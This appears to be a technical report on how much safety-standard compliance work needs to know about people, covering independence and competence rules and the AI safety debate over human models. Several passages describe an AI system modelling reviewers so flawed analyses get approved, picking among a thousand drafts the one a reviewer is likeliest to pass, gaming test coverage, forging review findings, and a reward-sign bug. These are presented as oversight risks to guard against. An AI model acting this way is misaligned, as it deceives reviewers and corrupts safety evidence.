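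Annex B lists signs of poor and good cultures. In a poor culture, nobody can trace who was accountable for a decision, and cost and schedule always come before safety. Managers fill review groups with people who will agree, and employees fear the consequences of raising concerns. In a good culture, people can trace who was accountable for each decision, and the reward system penalizes dangerous shortcuts. The company seeks different views, and management encourages people to disclose problems, including their own mistakes.

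An assessor can check most of these signs against records. The bonus scheme shows what the company rewards, and past projects show who chose the reviewers and what happened to those who objected. Fear is harder to detect from records. If no engineer has raised a concern for two years, there may have been nothing to raise, or everyone may have been too afraid. To tell which, the assessor would probably have to talk to engineers in private and predict how they, as a group, would act if they found a serious fault a week before release.

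However, the standard does not require the company to write this prediction down. Annex B is informative, and ISO states that informative content is guidance that should not be treated as a requirement or as complete. The company-wide part of the standard calls for the organization's rules and processes for functional safety, evidence of competence management and of a quality management system, and any reports of safety anomalies. A company can produce all of these without stating how P2 reacts to pressure.

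In ISO 26262, the controllability rating that helps to set the ASIL is an explicit prediction of what drivers will do, and the project must validate such assumptions. The culture clause does not require the project to predict what engineers will do and then test the prediction. IEC 61508 requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorized actions in all relevant phases of the lifecycle. If those phases include development, the analysis would have to cover a programmer who deliberately weakens the shutdown logic. But the analyst can examine what any programmer with access could do, without profiling P1.

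The documents required by the culture clause describe the organization. A system can draft a procedure for raising concerns if it knows who receives them, how quickly that person must respond and who takes over if the engineer disagrees with the answer. But these documents are weak evidence of culture, because a company where people are afraid to speak can have an excellent procedure on paper. An assessor who takes the clause seriously also needs some view of whether engineers dare to use the procedure. If the company gave that judgment to an AI system as well, the system would need something close to a model of the engineers.

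### The next editions

The third edition of IEC 61508 will require more information about people. IEC's list of significant changes to Part 1, which covers general requirements, includes more detailed competence requirements and new requirements on levels of independence. Part 1 and Part 3, which covers software, are both near publication. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft that national committees voted on earlier, extends the tables of minimum independence beyond functional safety assessment, the only activity that the second edition's two tables cover. The draft replaces them with a mandatory annex containing separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment, and it gives audits their own clause. The refinery project would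 then need to record who is separate from whom for more of its checks. The draft's list of significant changes did not mention competence, so the committee either added the competence requirements later or later decided to list them.

The draft also states that a safety strategy must consider the influence of humans on functional safety, but IEC limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. It brings some kinds of artificial intelligence into the standard's scope as well, but as algorithms in safety-related software, not as systems that write the management plan or fill in the competence records.

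Parts of ISO 26262's third edition have moved beyond working drafts. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on Part 8, whose scope still includes the interfaces between companies that share development work. Ballots on the hardware part and the general guidelines began the same day. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety certification company UL, forecast a release in 2027 at the earliest, which still looks plausible because these ballots run into January 2027.

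The clauses on culture, competence and the independence grades I0 to I3 are in Part 2 of ISO 26262. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute, shows that work on revising Part 2 began in October 2024. The 2018 text applies until ISO publishes the new one, so SA-3 still needs a reviewer from outside M1's department.

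## Formal models of the standards: what a compliance checker must represent

A program that checks a clause of a standard needs every relevant fact stated explicitly, even where a human reader could leave the clause vague. Several research groups have rewritten parts of DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 as arguments, data models or logical rules, and had to decide which facts about people to include. None of them was trying to minimize information about people, so their choices are a fair indication of what the standards require.

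### The argument inside DO-178C

In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon write out DO-178C as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system has some desired property. The top-level conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Premises support this conclusion, further premises support those, and evidence supports the lowest premises. Holloway and Graydon leave a step unexplained if neither DO-178C nor DO-248C gives a reason for it.

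At each level, the case consists of a *main argument* about the software and a *confidence argument* that gives reasons to believe the evidence. No premise of the main argument is about the developers. At Level D, the main argument has two premises: the high-level requirements properly refine what the aircraft's system engineers asked for, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. For the altitude alert, this means that R-112 matches the engineers' request and the code does what R-112 states.

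The independence premises that Level B adds are all in the confidence argument. Ten form their own group, and three more, on how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, are among the checks on the verification work. Each of the ten takes a claim that the case already makes at a lower level and adds that it "has been shown with independence". For instance, Level C requires the source code to comply with the low-level requirements, and Level B adds to that claim only a condition on who checked it. A program can represent the difference with one label for the author and another for the checker.

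According to Holloway and Graydon, the objectives of Level A differ from those of Level B only in matters of confidence, so Level A adds nothing to the main argument. *Making the Implicit Explicit* (Holloway, 2013) gave a preliminary classification of Level A's 71 objectives, in which 21 would probably belong to the main argument, 36 to the confidence argument and 14 to the context. Test coverage is a matter of confidence because software can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements, but people then have less reason to believe that it is. Independence is also a matter of confidence. If P1 had reviewed the altitude alert alone and still found the error at 1,000 feet, the corrected code would be just as good.

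Much of the confidence argument is technical, and its boundary with the main argument is partly a matter of judgement. Holloway and Graydon first put the low-level requirements in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument with the agreement of several DO-178C experts. But it is hard to see how independence could move into the main argument, since who checked the code does not affect what the code does.

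Every branch of the case ends in a data item, such as the verification results, so the case depends on the integrity of these items. Under DO-178C, they should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. Holloway and Graydon had to assume that the items have these characteristics, because the standard does not consistently require anyone to demonstrate them. For example, high-level requirements must be shown to be unambiguous, consistent and traceable at level D and above, but no objective directly requires proof that they are complete or modifiable. Holloway and Graydon suspect that assessors differ in how much of this proof they ask for, which would help explain why some applicants need more effort than others to gain approval.

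### Agents and competence in a model of IEC 61508

Companies often discover too late which evidence a certifier wants, and recovering it after development is expensive. To help with this, *Characterizing the Chain of Evidence for Software Safety Cases* (Panesar-Walawege, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2010) turns the software part of IEC 61508 into a data model. The model is based on the 1998 edition and has ten packages. It is a class diagram, which shows types of things and the links between them.

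| Package | Main entities |
|---|---|
| System | Programmable systems, hardware and software blocks, interfaces, user roles |
| Hazard | Hazards, what triggers them, risks, likelihood, consequences, targets |
| Requirements | Requirements, their sources, safety integrity levels, operating modes |
| Process | Phases, activities, techniques, agents, competence |
| Artifact | Specifications, descriptions, diagrams, instructions, lists, logs, plans, reports, requests |
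| Issue | Errors, failures, faults, human mistakes, proposed enhancements |
| Configuration management | Controlled items and changes to them |
| Justification | Assumptions and rationales |
| Guidance | Standards and recommended practices |
| Domain-specific | Lists of permitted values for a particular industry |

The model represents developers mainly in the process package, as *agents*. An agent is a person or an organization, identified by a type of role such as supplier or operator. Agents can be responsible for artifacts. The model also records the competence that each activity requires and each agent has, and one competence can include others. Other parts of the model represent the system's users, the people a hazard could injure and the person who asked for a requirement. As described, none of these entries covers what a person believes or wants.

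Panesar-Walawege and colleagues propose a rule for checking that the agent who carries out an activity has the necessary competence. In symbols, if $R(t)$ is the set of competences that activity $t$ requires and $C(a)$ is the set that agent $a$ possesses, the rule is

$$R(t) \subseteq C(a).$$

The refinery reviewer P2 has only reviewed shutdown logic with one pressure sensor. If the company records "one-sensor logic" and "three-sensor logic" as separate competences, the program will reject P2 for the new system. If it records only "shutdown logic", the program will accept P2. The program compares sets correctly in both cases, but the result depends on how finely an experienced person divided the competences beforehand.

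The paper describes no link between one agent and another. Without a relation such as "reports to" or "belongs to a separate department", a program could not apply IEC 61508's table of independence for assessors. Users can extend the model with new entities and links, so they could add such a relation. Its omission doesn't show that the standard can do without facts about how agents are related.

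To test the model, Panesar-Walawege and colleagues attended certification meetings for a maritime safety monitoring system and randomly picked 30 of the issues the certifier raised. Information collected under the model could have prevented or helped with 17 of them. The other 13 were unstated requirements, procedures and assumptions, or flaws in the safety argument. None of the study's seven categories of issue concerns competence, responsibility or independence. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one project and the researchers were judging their own model, but it suggests that certifiers spend much of their time on technical gaps.

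Three of the 30 issues were expectations of the certifier that the supplier had not met, such as the use of a particular notation. The proposed solution is for the certifier to write such expectations into the model, which then serves as a contract. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing of software modules at SIL 4, and a certifier who wants to insist on it can add a constraint that a program checks. The supplier then does not have to guess that preference, although the certifier may have others that are not written down.

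### Checking process plans by machine

A process plan states, before work begins, which tasks a project will carry out and with what resources. *A Safety-centered Planning-time Framework for Automated Process Compliance Checking* (Castellanos Ardila, 2021) presents a method for comparing such plans with a standard. A compliant plan lists the required tasks in sequence, with the personnel, work products, tools and methods for each.

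The railway software standard EN 50128 provides an example of personnel entries. In *Separation of Concerns in Process Compliance Checking*, Castellanos Ardila and Gallina encoded its architecture and design phase, which has seven tasks and three roles. The designer specifies the architecture, interfaces and design, and selects the coding standards. The integrator specifies two sets of integration tests, and the verifier writes the verification report. The designer must also be competent in safety design principles and in EN 50128 itself.

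One template records which role performs a task, and another gives the role a property, such as knowledge of EN 50128. Because the property is attached to the role, the engineer enters it once rather than for each of the designer's four tasks. When the method was published, the checking algorithm still needed an extension to take these entries into account.

A plan of this kind contains role records and some competence requirements, but it need not name anyone. The program can confirm that the plan requires a designer who knows EN 50128, but not that P1, who will do the job, knows it. It can also pass a plan that lists a separate designer and verifier even if P1 will fill both roles. Leaving out names reduces the personal information in the plan, but it prevents the program from checking independence between people.

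ISO 26262 proved harder to encode. In *Lessons Learned while Formalizing ISO 26262 for Compliance Checking*, Castellanos Ardila, Gallina and Governatori used a logic that was designed for contracts and can express obligations, permissions and exceptions. An expert in the logic, an expert in certification and a doctoral student spent ten five-hour sessions working out which parts of the 2011 edition to encode and how. They found seven recurring patterns, such as the inputs a phase needs before it can start.

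One pattern covers *tailoring*, in which a company departs from the standard and gives a rationale. The rule is roughly

$$\text{rationale attached} \Rightarrow [\mathrm{O}]\ \text{expert verifies rationale},$$

where $[\mathrm{O}]$ marks an obligation. A program can use this rule to check that an expert has approved the rationale, but not to judge whether the rationale is any good. The choice of methods works in a similar way. A company that uses the most strongly recommended methods owes a brief justification, and one that uses methods outside the standard's list owes a fuller one. In both cases, the last step in the rules is verification by an expert.

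Castellanos Ardila and colleagues did not encode the objectives, general information, notes and examples because these do not prescribe a process, though they recommend reading them for context. The rules they wrote by hand contained typing errors and inconsistencies, and the checking program could not read the first files. One error seems to remain in the published paper. Of the four rules for severity classes S0 to S3, two start from S2 and none from S3.

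The modelling effort did not fall much in a later case on space software. In *Compliance-aware Engineering Process Plans*, Castellanos Ardila, Gallina and Governatori call it significant but expect it to be worthwhile because engineers can reuse parts of the models.

These limits are common in the field. *Systematic Literature Review of Compliance Checking Approaches for Software Processes* (Castellanos Ardila, Gallina and Ul Muram) covers 41 studies published up to March 2021. The studies paid the most attention to tasks, work products and the order of work. Programs compared the plan with the standard, but people wrote most of the rules, and only about 10% of the methods had a fully implemented tool. One early checker for IEC 61508 matched people to tasks by "capability", which could mean a skill, some knowledge or any other attribute that the task required. That definition is broad enough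 for a company to add almost any fact about a person, whether or not the standard needs it.

Most of the methods check plans before the work starts. Castellanos Ardila and colleagues point out in their review that a compliant plan makes a good process possible but does not guarantee one, because people may not follow the plan. One of the 41 studies followed developers' work as it happened and checked it against constraints that included DO-178C, using an open-source drone project and an industrial air traffic control system. Such a checker can use records of who did what.

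### Four people and six items

An invented project shows how little the basic independence rule needs from such records. The analysis is this report's own and does not come from any of the works above. Four people, P1 to P4, produce six items for the altitude alert, and each item has one author and one verifier. For simplicity, the rule applies to all six:

$$\text{verifier}(x) \neq \text{author}(x).$$

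| Item $x$ | Author | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement R-112 | P3 | P1 | Pass |
| Low-level requirement L-7 | P1 | P2 | Pass |
| Source code, version 8 | P1 | P2 | Pass |
| File with the 1,000-foot threshold | P2 | P4 | Pass |
| Tests for L-7 | P2 | P3 | Pass |
| Tests for R-112 | P4 | P4 | Fail |

Suppose we change the labels throughout the table, so that P1 becomes P3, P2 becomes P4, P3 becomes P2 and P4 becomes P1. The author and verifier of the code are now P3 and P4, who are still different people, and P1 is now the person who verified their own tests. The first five items still pass and the last still fails.

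This holds for any renaming $\pi$ that gives different people different labels, because then

$$\pi(\text{verifier}(x)) = \pi(\text{author}(x)) \iff \text{verifier}(x) = \text{author}(x).$$

All 24 ways of rearranging four labels give the same six results. The rule therefore depends only on which labels are the same and which are different, so random numbers would work as well as names.

The rule ignores most of the differences between tables. Any of the four people could fill each of the table's twelve places, so there are $4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible tables. Treating tables that differ only in how the people are labelled as the same leaves 700,075 patterns. The rule then reduces each pattern to six pass-or-fail results, which have only 64 possible combinations.

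A checker could discard the labels once it had the six results, except that some rules compare people across items. At Level B, for example, the person who codes L-7 should not also write its tests. Here P1 wrote the code and P2 wrote the tests, so the project passes. To apply this rule, the checker has to keep the labels and store the links from the code and the tests to L-7. Those links are ordinary traceability data, and renaming the labels still does not change the result.

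The renaming has to be one-to-one. If P4 is labeled P4 as the writer of the tests for R-112 but P5 as their verifier, the checker will pass a case that should fail. The argument also covers only the information the rule uses. A system that reads P1's code might learn something about P1 from it, whatever the label.

### Adding managers and qualifications

ISO 26262's I2 grade requires the author and the verifier to have different direct superiors. Suppose that M1 supervises P1 and P2, M2 supervises P3 and P4, and both managers report to M0. I2 would not apply to these ordinary checks in practice, but running it on the same six items shows what it adds. Only R-112, the threshold file and the tests for L-7 pass. L-7 and its code now fail because P1 and P2 both report to M1.

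The program now has to store each person's superior in a reporting tree, which the labels connect to the table of items. If somebody swaps P2 and P3 in the table but not in the tree, P1 and P3 become the author and verifier of the code, which passes because they have different superiors. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the labels in the table alone, only the 8 that keep teammates together leave all six results unchanged. Renaming everyone in both records at once, managers included, still has no effect. The authority record therefore only enlarges the pattern the program checks, and the program can apply I2 without knowing anything about how M1 treats people.

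For I3, the program must also store who controls each group's resources and who can release the product. If M0 controls the budgets and the release for both teams, none of the six items meets I3. DO-178C requires quality assurance to have the power to insist on corrections. The program must store this power separately because it need not follow from a person's place in the reporting tree.

Competence requirements add facts about the people themselves. Suppose P1 and P2 have completed a course in the programming language, and P1 and P3 have worked on three earlier projects. If anyone who verifies code or data files must have taken the course, P2 may verify the code, but P4's check of the threshold file does not comply. Renaming everyone consistently still doesn't change the result. But these two facts distinguish all four people without labels, since P1 has both qualifications, P2 has only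 the course, P3 has only the project experience, and P4 has neither.

If the checker receives only a list of approvals, such as "P2 may verify code", it stores a yes or no for each person and task and cannot determine whether P2 qualified through a course or experience.

| Rule | What the checker must store | Renaming that leaves the result unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier is not the author | An author and a verifier label for each item | Any one-to-one renaming |
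| Coder of a low-level requirement does not write its tests | The same labels, plus trace links | Any one-to-one renaming |
| I2 | Labels and each person's direct superior | One that also covers the reporting tree |
| I3 | The same, plus control of resources and release | One that also covers these records |
| Verifier is competent | Labels, qualifications or approvals, and what each task requires | One that also covers the competence record |

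### What these rules do not capture

Some clauses are hard to model formally for reasons that have little to do with people. DO-178C requires accurate requirements but does not define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that the people involved had agreed on a definition elsewhere. They also argue that, for many claims, an assessor cannot judge whether the evidence is sufficient without reading the particular project's documents.

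The reasons behind the rules are often missing as well. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why, and still less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. This is a problem when an applicant proposes an unusual alternative, because a program that contains a rule without its purpose can detect that the project broke the rule, but not whether the alternative would serve just as well.

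Other clauses require judgements about people, such as whether someone's experience suits a new design (IEC 61508). A rule can require a record of that judgement, much as the ISO 26262 rules require an expert to verify a rationale, but a person still has to make the judgement. ISO 26262's culture clause is harder to check through a signed record, because comparing labels, reporting lines or certificates will not show whether engineers are afraid to object.

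A false record can also satisfy every rule in the table. Suppose P2 moves to a separate safety department, has all the required qualifications and signs the review of version 8 without opening the file. The labels differ, the departments are separate and the competence check passes. Checking for the six characteristics of DO-178C's data items may not reveal the problem either, because a false statement can be unambiguous, consistent and traceable. To find out whether P2 did the review, someone has to look for other evidence of it, such as P2's comments on the code, or ask P2 what the review found.

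## Arguments on whether compliance work needs a model of people

A program that only checks records can apply most rules about people using labels, reporting lines, budgets and lists of approvals. A system that writes the records, or arranges the work they describe, has a harder job and might need a model of people to do it well, or might acquire one in the process. AI safety researchers have debated whether to build systems without such models, and their arguments help identify which parts of compliance work carry that risk.

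### The case for avoiding human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving something that looks good after a short inspection. A human model in this sense is a model of those procedures, such as a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve a described outcome. A system that optimizes for predicted approval can become very good at winning approval while approval becomes a worse guide to what people want.

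In the brake controller project, people want software that brakes correctly, and the procedure is P2's review. Suppose that 80% of the safety analyses a system writes are sound, and that P2 accepts 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. These numbers are invented. The share of accepted analyses that are sound is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10} \approx 97\%.$$

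The system might have a model of P2 and use it to present flawed analyses so well that P2 accepts 60% of them. The share of accepted analyses that are sound would then fall to 86%, and flawed analyses would be about five times as common among the accepted ones. The system would write no more flawed analyses than before, but P2's acceptance would be weaker evidence that an analysis is sound.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing the human model does not remove the problem. If auditors reject a flawed design, the builders will probably debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours designs that get past the auditors. If five reviewers independently judged the same flawed analysis at P2's error rate, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would pass it. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than optimization inside the system, which happens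 much more often.

Their other main worry is that a bug could make a system pursue the wrong goal. In that case, they would rather the goal were abstract, such as solving puzzles, than close to human preferences. Their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed. This happened to OpenAI researchers who were training a language model on human ratings. A code change reversed the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to score lowest. The text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed a penalty that normally kept the model close to natural language. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. A similar bug in a system that only writes code for the altitude alert would probably produce code that fails its tests, but in a system that predicts P2's reactions, it might produce the errors P2 is least likely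 to notice.

Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that even abstract tasks leak some information about their makers. A solver can learn something about a puzzle's designer from the puzzle. A system can infer from requirement R-112 that somebody measures altitude in feet, can hear a tone and wants a warning 1,000 feet ahead. A domain-restricted system can therefore have little information about people, but it will always have some.

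To use such a system, people (or other systems without human models) would have to turn useful tasks into precise ones that do not depend on knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a serious difficulty in general. It is smaller in safety-critical software because the standards already require much of this translation. Once R-112 has been rewritten as L-7, which specifies "less than or equal to 1,000 feet", a system can write and test the code without working out what a pilot would want.

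### Human oversight and STEM AI

In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that avoiding human models also limits human oversight. When people give a system feedback on how it reasons, as well as on what it produces, they also give it information about themselves. Shah thinks this feedback could greatly improve safety, but a system that must learn very little about people would have to do without much of it.

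Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, since the code either passes or fails the test at 1,000 feet, but feedback on reasoning reflects what the overseers find clear, suspicious or convincing. Garrabrant and Shah broadly agreed on this. They also agreed that the extra information about people matters more in a field such as physics, where the task itself contains little of it, than in marketing, where a system has to learn about people anyway.

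By then, Garrabrant's main reason for caution had changed. With years of work, researchers might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it is reasoning about physics or people. Garrabrant thought it much harder to tell whether a system that models people does so to help or manipulate them. If so, a ban on all modelling of people would be easier to enforce than a ban on its misuse.

Shah was more hopeful about oversight and doubted that systems without human models could do enough useful work. Shah also thought the restriction would protect people less as systems became more capable, because a very capable system with its own goals would have a reason to learn about the people around it. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Their disagreement therefore matters less for a system that writes the altitude alert than for one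 that manages the project.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal for *STEM AI* describes a domain-restricted system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a system's internal workings, to make sure it considers nothing outside those fields. Hubinger noted that such a system might still create another system without the same limits. STEM AI also could not help with research on aligning AI with people, because that research requires thinking about people.

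L-7, its code and its tests would clearly fall within the limits of STEM AI, and labels such as P1 and P2 probably would too. A procedure for settling disputes between engineers and managers would fall outside those limits, so a company that used STEM AI would need someone else to write that part of the file.

By contrast, the more recent *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling what people believe an AI system did. People may form false beliefs about this in complex tasks, which makes their feedback misleading, and a model of those beliefs would help the system interpret the feedback correctly. For example, if P2 approves a file in the mistaken belief that a tool has already checked its arithmetic, a system that could represent this belief would give the approval less weight. The paper also proposes a relaxed condition, "belief model covering",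 to reduce the need for an exact model.

But the system would also learn from the same information that P2 is likely to miss an arithmetic error in that file. Training might improve while P2's final review became easier to defeat, and the paper's summary of its theory does not address the second effect. For compliance work, this is a reason to separate the people whose feedback trains a system from those who later audit its work.

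### Names and placeholders

None of these works discusses safety standards, so the four arguments below, and the replies to them, are this report's own application of the debate to compliance.

The simplest argument for needing a model of people is that compliance artifacts mention people, so whoever writes them must represent people. A safety plan assigns activities to people, and a review record has an author and a reviewer. But a system can write, "Person X reviews the code that Person Y wrote; X and Y must be different people." Someone at the company can then fill in the names from a file the system never opens. As the renaming argument showed, the independence rule gives the same result whichever labels the project uses.

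Placeholders are not enough when the surrounding wording depends on who or what replaces them. If a supplier writes the code, an aircraft project's plans must describe how the applicant will oversee that supplier. If the refinery company has never built three-sensor logic, that is a reason to use an outside assessor at SIL 3. The system needs these facts, but a person can supply them by filling in a short form on whether there is a supplier, who oversees it, and how many similar systems the company has built. The system can add the answers to the role and authority records without predicting anyone's behaviour.

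A better version of the argument is that a system that writes fluently about responsibility, approval and competence has probably learned from human writing, and so has learned a good deal about people. This is a fair description of large language models, but it concerns how developers built the system. DO-178C would allow the same plan if a simple program had filled in a template. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise treat training data as a choice, and expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

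### A review record is testimony

A test record and a review record can look alike in the project's files, but an assessor can check them in different ways. Anyone with version 8 and the test procedure can find out whether the test log is right by simulating an aircraft exactly 1,000 feet from the selected altitude and seeing whether the tone sounds.

The statement "P2 reviewed version 8 on 3 March" is testimony, because P2 vouches that an event took place. Nobody can repeat that event. A review of version 8 by P4 in April would not show whether P2 reviewed it in March.

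Neither writing skill nor knowledge of P2 can make the statement true. Even if a system had a human model good enough to predict every comment P2 would make on version 8, its prediction would not be P2's review, though it might help the programmer find errors. A human model is neither necessary nor sufficient for writing a true review record.

The system needs a report from P2 instead. It can prepare a form listing the item, version and requirement, and P2 can add the findings and sign them with a digital key that the system does not hold. Without this safeguard, a system whose developers reward it for complete files might fill in P2's findings itself.

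Arranging the review takes more steps, but each can follow a fixed rule. The system starts with the list of people approved to verify code and removes everyone who helped develop version 8. It sends the code and L-7 to one of the remaining people, here P2. If P2 doesn't reply within five working days, the system tells a named manager. When P2 returns signed findings, the system opens a problem report for each finding. After the programmer corrects the code, the system sends the new version back to P2. The system can do all this with labels, a list of approvals and the manager's position, without a theory of why P2 is late.

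These rules ensure that a reviewer signs, but not that the reviewer reads carefully. If the company also makes the system responsible for the quality of reviews, the system needs evidence of how P2 reviews. The company could plant known errors in practice files and count how many P2 finds. If P2 finds 12 of 20, the system can roughly estimate that P2 catches 60% of such errors, and it might assign a second reviewer.

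That estimate is already a rudimentary model of a person, since it predicts what P2 will do. A more detailed model, showing for instance that P2 often misses boundary errors in long files, would be equally useful for assigning reviews and for getting a flawed file past P2. A quality manager could withhold the results from the system and tell it only that version 8 needs two reviewers.

Tools can replace some testimony. If a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, performs one of P2's checks, an assessor can run the same analyser on the same version and compare the results. The assessor will still rely on testimony for some facts, such as whether a manager approved a change or whether quality assurance insisted on a correction.

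### Learning what reviewers accept

A system might also learn a model of people that nobody asked for. If its developers reward it each time a reviewer accepts a document, training reinforces whatever raises the acceptance rate. Accurate documents raise it, but putting a weak argument in an appendix that reviewers rarely read might raise it too. Because a project needs assessors' approval, compliance work might seem certain to teach a system what assessors let pass.

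This depends on the training signal, however, and the standards do not choose the signal.

| Training signal | How a system can score higher | What it can learn about reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and proofs | Write correct code, or exploit gaps in the tests | Very little |
| Automatic checks of records | Supply complete links and permitted labels, or meaningless entries that pass | Very little |
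| Faults that a reviewer lists | Avoid those faults, or hide them from that reviewer | What the reviewer notices |
| A reviewer's yes or no | Write better documents, or more persuasive ones | What the reviewer approves of |

DO-178C requires an applicant to satisfy the authority, but it doesn't require anyone to train a system on the authority's verdicts. Developers could train on tests, proofs and automatic checks, and keep human review for the finished work. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest something similar for AI safety research. They think some technical results from methods based on human feedback might carry over if an independent algorithm supplied the feedback instead. Experiments are needed to determine how far training for approval teaches a system to exploit reviewers.

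This reply seems right about what the standards require, but it is less reassuring about what companies will do, because they need their files accepted and so have a commercial reason to reward acceptance. Even if no developer trains on the verdicts, a company will tend to replace a system whose documents keep failing, which is the slower selection that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. The company could limit this by withholding some reviewers' verdicts from the team that adjusts the system, so that at least a few reviewers' judgements do not shape its output.

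Taking people out of the training signal protects the final review but also removes a useful source of correction. This is Shah's objection, and it applies on a small scale to the altitude alert. A set of tests can run every statement in the alert, for 100% coverage, and never check whether the tone sounds. A system could find this shortcut without any information about people. A human reviewer would probably object that the tests are pointless, but if that objection never reaches the training process, the system may keep producing such tests, and reviewers will have to catch them every time.

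### Schedules, staffing and escalation

Planning is the compliance task that comes closest to needing a model of people. A manager who writes "P1 completes SA-3 by 28 March" in a safety plan is predicting what P1 will do. An experienced manager may also allow for P1's habit of underestimating the work, or avoid sending a worried engineer to a supervisor who dislikes bad news.

Part of compliance work can be done with records and rules. If SA-3 covers 40 possible failures and earlier analyses took about two hours for each, it should take about 80 hours. This estimate is a prediction of what people will do, but an average over several analysts reveals little about P1. Escalation, which means passing an unresolved problem to someone with more authority, can also follow a rule. If the safety manager has not answered a concern within five days, the system can forward it to the head of the safety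 department without predicting whether the manager would have answered later.

ISO 26262 requires a safety plan but does not require software to produce all of it. The system can list the activities, their order and the independence each one requires, and the project manager can add names and dates.

A company whose system leaves staffing to managers gives up help that the standards allow a competitor to use. Shah has argued that the most useful AI systems will be those that can take in the most information about what people want. If the system receives the finished schedule, the schedule may also still reveal information about individuals, such as that P2 gets twice as long as P4 for similar reviews. The company can avoid most of this by returning only the deadline for each item, without saying who will do the work.

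The standards do not require companies to give an AI system knowledge of the people developing the software, but a company that wants one system to run the whole project will probably do so.

### Independent reviews and independent audits

Independence matters both in the standards and to Kumar and Garrabrant, but it means different things. In the standards, it depends on who did the work and sometimes on who has power over the reviewer. For Kumar and Garrabrant, an audit is more independent when there is less *mutual information* between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, that is, when knowing one tells you less about the other.

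Both ideas are meant to prevent the source of an error from also influencing the check. LDRA gives an example from model-based development, in which engineers build a detailed model of the design and may generate code from it. If they also verify the software against that model, the two may agree even though the model differs from the real world, for example by having a quantity's sign reversed. LDRA therefore stresses additional checks against the requirements. An AI system that has learned P2's standards creates a similar link between the design and the reviewer.

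The ideas come apart once an author knows the reviewer well.

| Author and reviewer | Independent under DO-178C's verification rule? | Independent audit? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 writes the code; P2, a colleague of six years, reviews it | Yes | Partly, since P1 knows P2's habits |
| A domain-restricted system writes the code; P2 reviews it | Yes | Largely |
| A system trained on P2's past verdicts writes the code; P2 reviews it | Yes | No |
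| A domain-restricted system writes the code under P1's direction; P1 reviews it | Doubtful, since P1 may count as a developer | Largely |

The three standards' independence rules do not limit what an author may know about a reviewer. LDRA even lists better communication with other departments as an advantage of in-house verification teams. It also advises applicants to contact the authority's representatives early to confirm what independence they expect. This is sensible advice for human developers because it can reveal a misunderstanding before anyone has wasted months of work.

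It does give applicants information about their assessors, but some of that information is harmless. Kumar and Garrabrant compare an audit to an exam, where a high score shows more if the student studied the material than if they only practised on past tests. An assessor's stated expectation that a second person will write the tests for L-7 is like a syllabus, because meeting it means doing the required work. Knowing that an assessor never opens the appendix only helps an applicant leave work out. A company can give a system the stated expectations without giving it the assessor's history.

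The standards also guard against pressure to approve work, which an audit with low mutual information does not. If a domain-restricted system writes SA-3 and M1 orders P2 to approve it, restricting what the system knows about people does not protect P2 from that pressure. ISO 26262's I3 grade addresses it, so a company would need both the restriction and the standard's protection.

Knowledge of a reviewer is also more dangerous in a system than in a colleague. P1 may know that P2 rarely checks units, but has time to write only a few versions of SA-3. A system could generate a thousand versions and submit the one most likely to pass according to its model of P2. P2's approval would then be poor evidence that SA-3 is sound, even if P2 worked in another department under another manager and met every condition of I3. A company that relied on such reviews would need a rule that the standards do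 not contain, such as keeping P2's past verdicts away from the system that writes SA-3.

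## Experiments with language models that write and judge safety documents

Experiments with language models give some evidence of how much a system needs to know about people to write good safety documents. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 publications from 2023 to 2026 that apply language models to safety engineering or discuss doing so. Of these, 26 discuss ideas without a full implementation, and another 38 rely mainly on careful prompting. An expert often checks the output, but the publications don't always define what the expert has to do.

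None of the researchers below set out to measure how much a system needs to know about an organization, but their prompts and data show what information each system was given. A language model has also learned a great deal about people from its training text. If it writes a good requirement from a prompt that mentions nobody, it didn't need information about that particular organization, but a domain-restricted system might still fail at the same task.

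### Requirements and trace links

*Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, a 2026 workshop paper by Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi, reports 138 experiments on a task much like turning R-112 into L-7. The researchers asked three models to rewrite requirements from ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, so that each fitted a fixed template with one action and any conditions. They used 98 requirements on error handling and on communication within the system. The research group had already rewritten these by hand as 146 shorter ones, which served as the reference answers.

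A program scored how well a model split up compound requirements ($A$), chose templates ($T$) and filled in the blanks ($F$):

$$\text{overall score} = 0.2A + 0.4T + 0.4F.$$

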